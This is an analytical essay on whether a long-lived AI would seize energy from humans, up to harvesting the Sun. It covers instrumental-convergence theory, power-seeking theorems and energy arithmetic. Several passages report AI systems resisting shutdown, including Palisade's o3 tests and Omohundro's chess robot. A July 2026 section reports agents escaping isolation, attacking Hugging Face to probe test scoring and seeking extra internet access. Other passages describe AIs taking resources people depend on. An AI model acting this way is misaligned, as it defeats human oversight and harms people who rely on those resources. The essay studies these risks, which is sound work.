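# Would a Long-Lived AI Compete with Humans for Energy, and Would It Harvest the Sun?

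## What is the argument, and how much energy is at stake?

Several writers on artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently advanced AI would seek ever more energy, and that people would lose out. In the longest-term version, the AI aims to survive for millions or billions of years, comes into conflict with people over energy on Earth, and eventually captures the Sun's light or takes the Sun apart for fuel. The argument draws on astronomy, decision theory and economics. It is about machines that nobody has built, mainly a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

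Some parts of the argument are much better supported than others. Astronomers have measured how much light the Sun gives off, and simple arithmetic gives the amount that falls on Earth. Claims about what a superintelligence would want or could build are conjecture, even when they appear alongside exact figures.

### The six steps

1. The AI has a goal that reaches far into the future.
2. More energy serves that goal.
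3. No amount of energy is enough.
4. The AI becomes able to take energy on the scale of a planet or a star.
5. Taking it removes what people need.
6. Nothing (care for people, trade, law or force) makes the AI leave them that share.

Here, a system has a goal if it picks the actions most likely to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Staying in operation can be either. Engineers might make survival a final goal, or they might assign a system to watch over a nuclear waste store for 100,000 years, which would give it an instrumental reason to keep operating that long.

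Step 1 also assumes that the agent is patient. Economists describe patience with a discount rate, how much less an agent values a benefit for each year of delay. At 1 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away is worth about 1/20,000 as much as the same benefit today. Only an agent with a rate very close to zero has much reason to plan around the lifetime of a star.

Step 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, energy among them.

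The argument depends heavily on step 3, which is easy to overlook. Some goals are satiable, meaning that an agent can meet them fully, after which more resources add nothing. An AI with a satiable goal might run on the output of a few power stations for as long as they last. In *The Sun is big*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, concedes that the argument has an "implicit lemma" here. It assumes that at least one superintelligence will push hard enough to use all the sunlight, when every one of them might have stopped at a few gigawatts. He gives reasons for expecting this, chiefly that companies earn more from AI systems that try harder.

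Step 4 has a larger and a smaller version. In the smaller one, an AI could take over the surface of one planet without ever getting near the Sun, and it would still threaten everyone living on that planet.

Step 5 is mostly a matter of physics, since people depend on plants, which need light. Step 6 is about motives and institutions. Much of the debate concerns an indifferent AI, which neither values nor opposes human welfare. Indifference removes care from the list in step 6 but leaves trade, law and force, each of which needs its own answer.

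### Power, energy and Earth's share of sunlight

Moving, heating or computing anything takes energy, which physicists measure in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws roughly 2,000 watts while it heats. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large power station, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Larger figures below are written as powers of ten, where 10^13 is a one followed by thirteen zeros.

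Energy is conserved when it is used, but all of it ends up as waste heat, which can do little or no further work and which the user must radiate away. An AI could therefore run short of free energy, which is energy that can still do work.

The Sun offers energy as a flow of light and a store of hydrogen. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting a star, would catch much or all of its light. Star lifting would remove matter from the star, including hydrogen, to store it, use it or slow the star's burning. An agent in a hurry cares mostly about the flow, but one that hopes to last for a trillion years also has to think about the store, because hydrogen burned to make light that escapes into space can't be used later.

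How much of the flow comes our way? Seen from the Sun, Earth is a small disc with radius R and area πR². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is one area divided by the other:

share = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Yudkowsky gives R as 6.4×10^6 metres and d as 1.5×10^11 metres. Putting those in:

share = (6.4×10^6 / 3.0×10^11)² ≈ 4.5×10^-10

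That is one part in 2.2 billion. The same ratio appears in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the percentage printed beside it (0.0000045%) is a hundred times too large.

The annotated edition of the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) gives the Sun's total output as 3.8×10^26 watts. A reader's note in that edition puts world energy use in 2013 at 18 terawatts. Consumption has risen since, so 2×10^13 watts is a fair round figure for current use. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated.

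| | Power | Where the figure comes from | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human body | 100 W | Yudkowsky | |
| Eight billion human bodies | 8×10^11 W (800 GW) | 100 W × 8 billion | 8 billion |
| World energy use | about 2×10^13 W | 2013 estimate, rounded up | 25 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7×10^17 W | Earth's share × the Sun's output | 8,500 |
| The Sun's output | 3.8×10^26 W | astronomical measurement | 2.2 billion |

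The figure of 100 watts for the human body roughly matches what an adult eats. Over a day, it comes to 8.6 million joules, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories.

Sunlight delivers as much energy to Earth in about an hour as humanity uses in a year. The Sun gives off as much in one second as humanity would use in 600,000 years at the present rate. An AI could in principle get a thousand times more power than the world economy uses by collecting sunlight on Earth, though it would have to cover a good part of the planet. To get a trillion times more, it would have to collect the Sun's output in space.

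The table also gives two different figures for how much energy people need. Yudkowsky uses 800 gigawatts, the power that keeps eight billion human bodies running. That figure counts the energy in the food people eat. It leaves out the sunlight that grows the food, which is far larger because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them. It also leaves out the energy that keeps the oceans liquid and the rain falling. Keeping the living Earth as it is would take close to all of the 1.7×10^17 watts of sunlight that reaches it. That is about 200,000 times the minimum for human bodies, but both amounts are tiny compared with the Sun's output. Some people conclude that a superintelligence could spare humanity by giving up almost none of the energy available to it. Yudkowsky replies that it would still have to want to give up even that small amount.

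### Where the argument comes from

The idea of rebuilding a planetary system to get more energy is older than the idea that an AI might do it. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the older idea to science fiction of the 1930s. Dyson then proposed that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with collectors, which would be detectable by their infrared glow.

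Dyson argued that matter and energy ultimately limit the growth of a technically advanced species. He generously estimated humanity's energy supply in 1960 at 10^13 watts, compared with the Sun's output of about 4×10^26 watts. At 1 percent a year, population and industry would grow by a factor of 10^12 in roughly 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. At that rate, energy use would grow from today's level to the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years (arithmetic). Dyson claimed only that such growth might have happened in other solar systems, not that it would happen in ours.

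Dyson's beings are not AIs, and they expand outward because of Malthusian pressure, the tendency of a population to grow until it strains its resources. This pressure serves as step 3 in his version of the argument. A population that stopped growing would never need a star, however intelligent it became.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in the proceedings of a 2008 AI conference, bases the argument on an AI's goals instead of population growth. It describes "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them, including a tendency to acquire resources. In the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. He does not mention the Sun, but he argues that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including this one. The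 robot has no built-in reason to care who gets hurt while it collects them.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence and extended the claim about resources to a much larger scale. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* later brought these ideas to a wide readership. In the paper, he argues that a superintelligence could use far more than one planet's resources, even if it had no rivals to impress and needed only a modest supply to run its own mind. Extra resources would let it think faster, run for longer, keep backups and build defences. He adds that an agent may not find the effort worthwhile if it has no easy way to reach those resources or faces competitors as strong as itself.

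The best-known line in this literature comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Read literally, as a point about matter, this is a weak motive. Eight billion people weigh roughly 5×10^11 kilograms and Earth weighs 6×10^24, so human bodies make up less than one part in ten trillion of the planet's mass. A later wording makes better sense of the motive. In a list of statements he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan (2016) reprinted with replies, Yudkowsky says that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use that is given up. On that reading, what the AI would give up includes the land, water and sunlight that keep people alive, which are worth far more than the atoms in their bodies.

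More recent versions of the argument include the Sun. Yudkowsky's essay responds to the common claim that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no use for Earth. He argues that a system that wants all the energy it can get would also want the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and rock to build with, and that leaving these alone would slow it down. The supplement then discusses Dyson spheres and star lifting.

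Unlike these works, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong makes long survival the AI's main purpose. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that an AI planning over billions of years would treat the Sun's hydrogen the way a company treats a finite oil reserve, and would dim the Sun to make the fuel last. In this version, even care for people fails as a safeguard, because an AI trying to keep humanity going for as long as physically possible would have the same reason to dim the Sun, which would freeze the Earth. The post states the position clearly but deserves little weight as evidence. LessWrong marked it as falling short of the site's standard for new contributors, and it contains at least one plain error, describing the faint background radiation that fills space as slowly warming when it is cooling.

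### Energy use, harm and fighting

The argument involves three claims that can each be true without the others, though people who discuss it often treat them as one. The claims are that an AI would use a great deal of energy, that this would harm people, and that the AI and humans would end up fighting.

Steps 1 to 4 imply that the AI would use a lot of energy, but that alone would not harm anyone. If a swarm of collectors caught all of the Sun's light except the thin cone that falls on Earth, and somehow kept its waste heat away from the planet, its owner would have more than 99.9999999 percent of the Sun's output and people would still have their daylight. The amount of energy the AI would use does not determine whether anyone could or would build the swarm that way.

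Harm requires steps 5 and 6, and it can happen long before an AI harvests the Sun's energy. It depends on where the AI gets its energy and who was relying on that source. World energy use is about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output (arithmetic). If an AI took even that much from the power stations people already depend on, hospitals would lose power and food would spoil.

A fight requires two sides that can each hurt or hinder the other and that fail to reach terms, and none of the six steps establishes this. A builder who paves over an anthill harms the ants without fighting a war. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of people as the stronger versions suppose, people might lose sunlight in a similar way. If it were only somewhat ahead, people could resist, but they would also have something to bargain with. A fight can also start when little energy is at stake. In Omohundro's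 example, the chess robot resists the person who comes to unplug it, even though it would lose only its next game.

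## Why would an AI want to last, and why would it then seek energy?

Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because it can't win games without power. An AI whose final goal is survival might behave much the same way for a long time.

An AI that needs to last only to guard nuclear waste has no reason to outlive the danger from the waste, or to prefer itself to a successor that would guard the store equally well. An AI that values its own survival as an end in itself always has a reason to continue, and it would accept a successor only if its designers had defined survival loosely enough for the successor to count.

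Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the instrumental case as a comparison between two plans:

V(continue) > V(stop)

An agent has an instrumental reason to stay in operation only if it can expect more value from a plan that keeps it running than from one that lets it shut down, judged by its own goal and after all costs. It may have no such reason if its task is complete, another system can take over, or its goal gives weight to an authorised shutdown. Even an agent that has this reason may be unable to resist being shut down.

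Most sources, though not the LessWrong post, rely on the instrumental version, which doesn't require designers to choose survival as a final goal. In a 2014 remark that Taylor (2016) quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that a capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task."

### Having energy and going after it

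Omohundro derives the AI drives he describes from the single assumption that a system chooses its actions rationally to pursue some goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists these drives as gathering resources, becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. A system stops making progress toward almost any goal once it is disabled, and it needs energy to keep running, so an agent with a reason to last also has a reason to secure an energy supply.

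Bostrom pairs this reasoning with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, we can't count on a superintelligence to have goals we would like, but we can still predict some of what it will do. In a fairly cautious passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, he expects agents with no intrinsic interest in their own survival to "care instrumentally to some degree" about it. Such an agent could still give up its existence for fairly little in return.

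Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence also combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

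Thorstad also argues that the degree of power-seeking matters. An argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control, and most creatures that want some power want far less. Similarly, an AI could want a reliable electricity supply without wanting the entire output of a star.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace these intuitions with mathematics. The simplest result is another inequality from Sienicki and Sienicki. Take the set of plans open to an agent, then enlarge the set without removing anything from it:

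best V in the larger set ≥ best V in the smaller set

The proof takes one line because the best of the old plans is still available. (Strictly, the inequality compares upper limits, because an infinite set may have no single best plan.) It assumes that the goal and the environment stay the same, and that the old plans keep their value and have no new drawbacks. Under those conditions, a chess robot with twice as much electricity can do at least as well on average as before.

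Doing "at least as well" with more options can mean doing no better. Gallow comments that, in results of this type, cost-free power is valuable in the same sense as cost-free birthday candles. Assuming that the options are free also leaves out most of what makes acquiring them difficult in practice. Building a power station takes time and materials, and seizing one may provoke its owners. Sienicki and Sienicki say that V must account for such effects, and that the larger set of options may then no longer be better. They also note that a trained system may fail to use the new options well.

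Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a less obvious result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, moves to a state and collects that state's reward. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the highest possible total reward, where the reward at each step counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier. A patient agent has γ close to 1.

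They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down can never leave that state, so it gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so having more options gives it more power.

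Turner and colleagues work out what "most" goals favour by swapping the rewards among the states and counting how many arrangements favour each choice. If one state offers equivalents of all another state's options, plus others, at least as many arrangements favour the state with more options. Shutdown offers only one option, which is to stay shut down. If a very patient agent could settle permanently in any of ten states, one of them shutdown, random rewards would make shutdown the best choice about one time in ten (arithmetic). Patience matters because an agent whose discount factor, γ, is zero considers only its next reward, so the number of options available later doesn't affect its choice.

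This is better support for avoiding shutdown than for wanting a star's energy. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose freely among k states has power k/(k + 1), so going from one option to two adds 1/6, but going from 99 to 100 adds about 1/10,000. The gains may not level off like this for other goals. The paper only conjectures that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It also covers only optimal policies and leaves the policies that real systems learn to future work.

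Thorstad objects to counting states as a way to predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, so designers could solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same has given up counting states as a guide to behaviour. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to put odds on what an AI will do. It is a weaker objection to the simpler point that an AI with work left to do outside Dreamland could not do that work from inside.

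*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world of separate regions, in which an agent can use resources from one region to act in another. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score. In the paper's example, humans live in such a region.

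Let u be the highest total score the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from the humans' region. Suppose the agent can take resources from that region in a way that yields at least as many resources as it uses, and that the proceeds would let it reach a total above u. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that the region's state can change its score by at most Δ, it still takes the resources whenever they allow a total elsewhere greater than u + Δ.

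They illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose the humans' region has four cells and the other regions contain twelve 0s. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn six of its own cells to convert the other six. If it also burns the humans' four cells, it needs to burn only four of its own and can convert the other eight.

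Making the agent also value 1s in the humans' region doesn't help much. It will then burn or rewrite almost every 0 there, regardless of what the inhabitants wanted done with them.

Applying the model to Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter. The living matter holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an agent with a long future would care much more about the land and the light than about the forests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even with larger supplies elsewhere, an AI would leave Earth alone only if taking its energy used more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible.

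The model does not specify how large those costs are, including any that other parties might impose. It also assumes much of what step 1 has to establish. The agent scores only the final state, so it will accept any delay for a slightly better ending. It knows how its world works and can find the best plan. It also exists outside that world, so nothing can destroy it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic, but they expect a powerful system that approximates it to strip the same regions of resources if it can work out how.

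More realistic models may be too hard to analyse. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists what a model would need to test an argument that extreme optimisation leads to extinction. An agent in the model must be able to take apart almost anything. Some outcomes must represent human extinction, and an action can't count as "harm" merely because it is labelled that way. The model should also include at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as other agents that react flexibly or the ability to make copies. Each requirement makes it harder for experts to find the best strategy and prove that it is best. The toy world of 0s and 1s is easy to solve partly because no other agent in it can resist.

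### Do random goals favour survival?

Gallow's main argument assumes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's goals. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world could turn out, with each number drawn at random and independently of the others. Given any two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only choice is whether to seize a power station or leave it alone, we should give each option a probability of one half.

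Gallow does find some biases when Sia has three or more options or makes a series of choices. She leans towards actions with more predictable results, though the bias is small in his illustration, where the odds of her choosing each of three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent. She also leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever prize she now prefers. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If the three possible outcomes have independent scores from the same distribution, the chance works out to two in three.

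The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow's example shows that this bias can work against staying alive. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Because roulette can lead to more decisions, Sia is more likely to play if her desires are chosen at random. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

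The answer depends largely on which goals we count. In the models of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, value depends on the state of the world, so an agent can't object to the act of taking resources. Gallow allows for an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and would rather not interrupt its calculations to take over the planet. A defender of Bostrom can reply that companies build AI systems to produce results, which usually takes energy, and don't pick their goals at random from all possible goals.

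I find that reply persuasive, but it changes the argument. It depends on the kind of goal people are likely to give an AI, whereas the original claim was that we could predict what an AI will do without knowing its goal. Gallow mentions that training might shape an AI's desires but sets the point aside.

*The Veto Variable* makes a narrower defence. It points out that even Gallow's analysis finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and options, but concedes that the analysis finds none towards survival. Gallow himself accepts that an agent biased towards keeping its desires might resist a shutdown if it expected people to change its goals while it was off.

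Keeping the same goal is especially important in the longest-term version of the argument, since a million-year plan fails if the goal drifts in the first thousand years. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. One reply is that the agent makes the decision while it still has the goal, so if it ranks its options by their expected results, it will rank abandoning the goal low. But this reply doesn't cover goals that shift without the agent choosing to change them, as might happen gradually through retraining or copying errors.

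In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions what it means to say that energy "promotes" a goal, which the argument takes for granted. It might mean that energy makes the goal more likely to come about, or that it fits the goal in some other way. He argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model avoids the word by comparing the total value of whole plans, but it assumes an agent that can make such comparisons.

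Others doubt that advanced minds would have one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that having several competing values helps an intelligent system adapt to an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them. This makes single-minded pursuit of energy less likely. Still, an AI with several goals can have more uses for energy than an AI with one. People are protected by a value that counts against taking energy from them, and by the theorem involving Δ, that value must be strong enough.

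### What current models do

Arguments about superintelligence are still theoretical, but researchers have started testing whether existing AI models resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. In the group's early tests, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

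Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The instructions told the models to finish the problems and also to let the computer shut down, without making clear which took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared in their tests. The Palisade paper also found that the wording made a large difference, but reports that some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

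An AI with survival as a final goal would have little reason to accept shutdown just because its instructions were clearer, unless it was hiding that goal. The results fit better with models that had learned to finish tasks and sometimes gave finishing them too much weight. Such models resemble Omohundro's chess robot, except that the robot keeps resisting shutdown after someone explains the rules.

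A stronger example comes from July 2026, though it was an accident and not a controlled experiment. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which some tasks mistakenly had no legitimate solution. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the incident, and METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

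In a podcast interview that September, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described a broader pattern of agents putting considerable effort into getting better internet access. In their written reasoning, they often treated this as a general capability that might help the whole group. That is about as close as the evidence comes to an AI acquiring resources unasked because they might be useful later. Some agents also gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, as one would expect if staying in operation was a means to an end.

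Ambiguous instructions may also have contributed. Agents given impossible tasks in a hacking test could have treated hacking the test itself as part of the job. That explains the attack better than the work on general internet access. Without a comparison group given only solvable tasks, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour the impossible tasks caused.

Thorstad gives an opposing example. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence of what agents will do over several days of work when nobody asks them such a question.

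### From one task to a million years

All of these observations concern single tasks or tests. A million years is roughly a hundred million times longer than a test lasting a few days. In the shutdown experiments, the instructions supplied the goal, which had no further role once the run ended. An agent that planned to harvest the Sun's energy over a million years would have to keep the same goal for all that time, and through repairs, upgrades, new owners and retraining.

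The experiments also don't measure patience. A model that interferes with a shutdown to solve the next maths problem could still care very little about the distant future. Better evidence of patience would be a system that repeatedly gave up success on its current task for a benefit in the distant future, and kept doing so after its developers changed it. The July incident does suggest that agents can adopt useful intermediate aims that nobody assigned to them. If a system already had a goal reaching millions of years ahead, the same tendency could lead it to seek energy on a much larger scale.

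An operator could give a capable AI such a goal on purpose. Assigning it the nuclear waste job, for example, would fulfill much of step 1.

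## How much energy does lasting a very long time require?

Suppose the operator of the nuclear waste store wanted the AI to stand guard for five billion years, about as long as the Sun will go on burning hydrogen in its core. Let the whole installation draw one gigawatt without a break. A year has about 3.16×10^7 seconds, so the total is:

10^9 W × 5×10^9 years × 3.16×10^7 seconds per year ≈ 1.6×10^26 J

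The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 joules every second, so standing guard for five billion years would take less than half a second of its output.

The AI could also run on stored fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy, or 6.3×10^14 joules per kilogram. At perfect efficiency, the AI would need 2.5×10^11 kilograms of hydrogen, the amount in a little over two cubic kilometres of water. Nobody can build such a reactor yet, and a real one would waste some of the energy. An AI in sunlight wouldn't need a reactor. In space near Earth, it would need about four square kilometres of collectors that turned 20 percent of the light into electricity.

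The gigawatt is an assumption, but a much larger figure would lead to the same conclusion, that bare survival does not require a star. If humanity kept up its present energy use for five billion years, it would use a little over two hours of the Sun's output. A one-gigawatt system would need all the Sun's hydrogen only if it had to last about 3×10^28 years (arithmetic). Dyson (1979) estimated in *Time Without End* that even the longest-lived stars will use up their fuel within about 10^14 years.

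### What the energy pays for

Machines wear out, so the AI needs some of the gigawatt for repairs. Suppose it replaces 100,000 tonnes of equipment every ten years and uses a billion joules on each kilogram, roughly twenty times the electricity a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. That takes about a third of a gigawatt. The AI can recycle the old parts, because atoms don't wear out on these timescales.

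Thinking also has a minimum cost. The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit takes at least 2.9×10^-21 joules at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, and a hundredth of that at 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space. One watt at room temperature could power up to 3.5×10^20 erasures a second, though today's chips use far more energy than the minimum.

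Erasing a bit takes energy because it loses information. Before the erasure, the bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The basic laws of physics don't let two different pasts merge into one, so the difference has to end up as heat in the surroundings. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general rule that going from n equally likely states to m releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat, whatever the computer is made of. Physicists have demonstrated the principle in the laboratory, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews recent experiments.

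Refrigeration doesn't get around the limit. An ideal refrigerator in a 300 K room needs 99 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a computer at 3 K. Adding that work to the energy used for the erasure gives exactly the minimum energy for the same erasure at 300 K (arithmetic). Running cold saves the AI energy only if it can radiate its heat directly into a cold sky.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by never erasing anything. As Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a machine can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards until it returns to its starting state. Engineering work on this is at an early stage. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that Ice River, an experimental chip from the London startup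 Vaire Computing, reuses part of its energy and cuts power use by around 30 percent.

Even a perfect reversible computer would use some energy. Heat and stray particles flip bits, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives the energy required as kT ln 2 for each bit of noise expelled, so the total grows with the length of the computation, however rare the errors are. Sandberg and colleagues add that clearing new memory takes the same energy per bit.

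These energy needs never end, but they can be very small. A memory of 10^20 bits would fill about 12 million one-terabyte drives. Erasing and rewriting every bit once a second, at 300 K and at the Landauer limit, would take 0.3 watts. Equipment a million times less efficient would use 300 kilowatts, still a tiny part of the gigawatt. Errors also become much rarer when a higher energy barrier, B, holds each bit in place. The chance that heat will flip a bit is proportional to e^(−B/kT), so doubling the barrier roughly turns a one-in-a-million chance into one in a trillion.

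### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

An agent that wants to last forever has a harder problem, because running at constant power will eventually use up any finite store of energy. Dyson proposed that it could live at lower temperatures and think more slowly. He assumed that thought depends on structure rather than flesh, and that a suitable copy of a creature, built to run in colder surroundings, would have the same experiences at a slower pace. At half the temperature, it would have half as many thoughts per second and each thought would use half as much energy, so it would need only a quarter of the power.

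A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the creature wakes, spends half its remaining energy, and sleeps until the temperature of its surroundings has halved. When it wakes again, it can have as many thoughts as last time for half the energy. Its active periods use 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its original energy store. The total never exceeds that store, but the number of thoughts grows without limit.

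Dyson's hypothetical creature also needed to sleep to get rid of waste heat. He calculated that the most heat a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, a creature that was always awake couldn't cool itself. If it slept part of the time, it could keep radiating heat while producing almost none.

In his worked example, the creature's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Its rate of thought is proportional to the product of the two, and its power has one more factor of temperature:

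thoughts per year ∝ t^(−3/4), so total thoughts grow as t^(1/4), without limit

energy per year ∝ t^(−9/8), so total energy stays finite

When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, a creature that began at 300 K would operate at about 9.5 K and be awake about 3 percent of the time (arithmetic). Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could continue forever on 6×10^30 joules by cooling and hibernating in this way. He described this as about eight hours of the Sun's output, but at 3.8×10^26 watts the Sun emits that much energy in about 4.4 hours.

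Dyson's scheme needs a universe that keeps getting colder. In the late 1990s, astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) causes this acceleration, space will always have a faint glow at a fixed temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that temperature as about 2.7×10^-30 K. It sets a minimum on the energy each thought requires, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

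Krauss and Starkman argue that the hibernation scheme would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which takes energy to run and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A finite creature also has finite memory, so it must eventually erase old memories to form new thoughts. They still conclude that creatures with metabolisms like ours could find enough energy to live for more than 10^50 years.

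In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney accept that a cosmological constant would make Dyson's scheme fail, but show that the scheme can work if whatever drives the universe's accelerating expansion weakens over time. The background temperature then keeps falling, in many cases fast enough for the scheme to work. They also dispute the claim that any finite system must run out of lower energy states, though they call their argument speculative. They agree that a creature living this way could hold only a finite number of memories.

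This dispute hardly matters for an agent with any ordinary deadline, because a one-gigawatt system could run for a trillion years on 83 seconds of the Sun's output. For an agent that wants to last as long as possible, Krauss and Starkman's pessimistic answer supports step 3 more than Dyson's does. A few hours of the Sun's output could be enough forever if Dyson is right, so collecting more would add nothing. If Krauss and Starkman are right, no amount is enough, and every extra joule lets the agent last a little longer.

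### Paying for safety

Running out of energy is only one way to stop existing. A machine can also burn, crash or come under attack, and an AI might use a lot of energy to prevent such things.

Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that any fixed yearly risk is eventually fatal. With a risk of one in a million per year, a system has even odds of lasting about 690,000 years and practically no chance of lasting five billion. Its chance of surviving forever can stay above zero only if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year and then shrinks by about 1 percent of its current value each year. By Eubanks's formula, the total danger over all future time equals that of 100 years at the starting risk, so the system has about a 37 percent chance of surviving forever.

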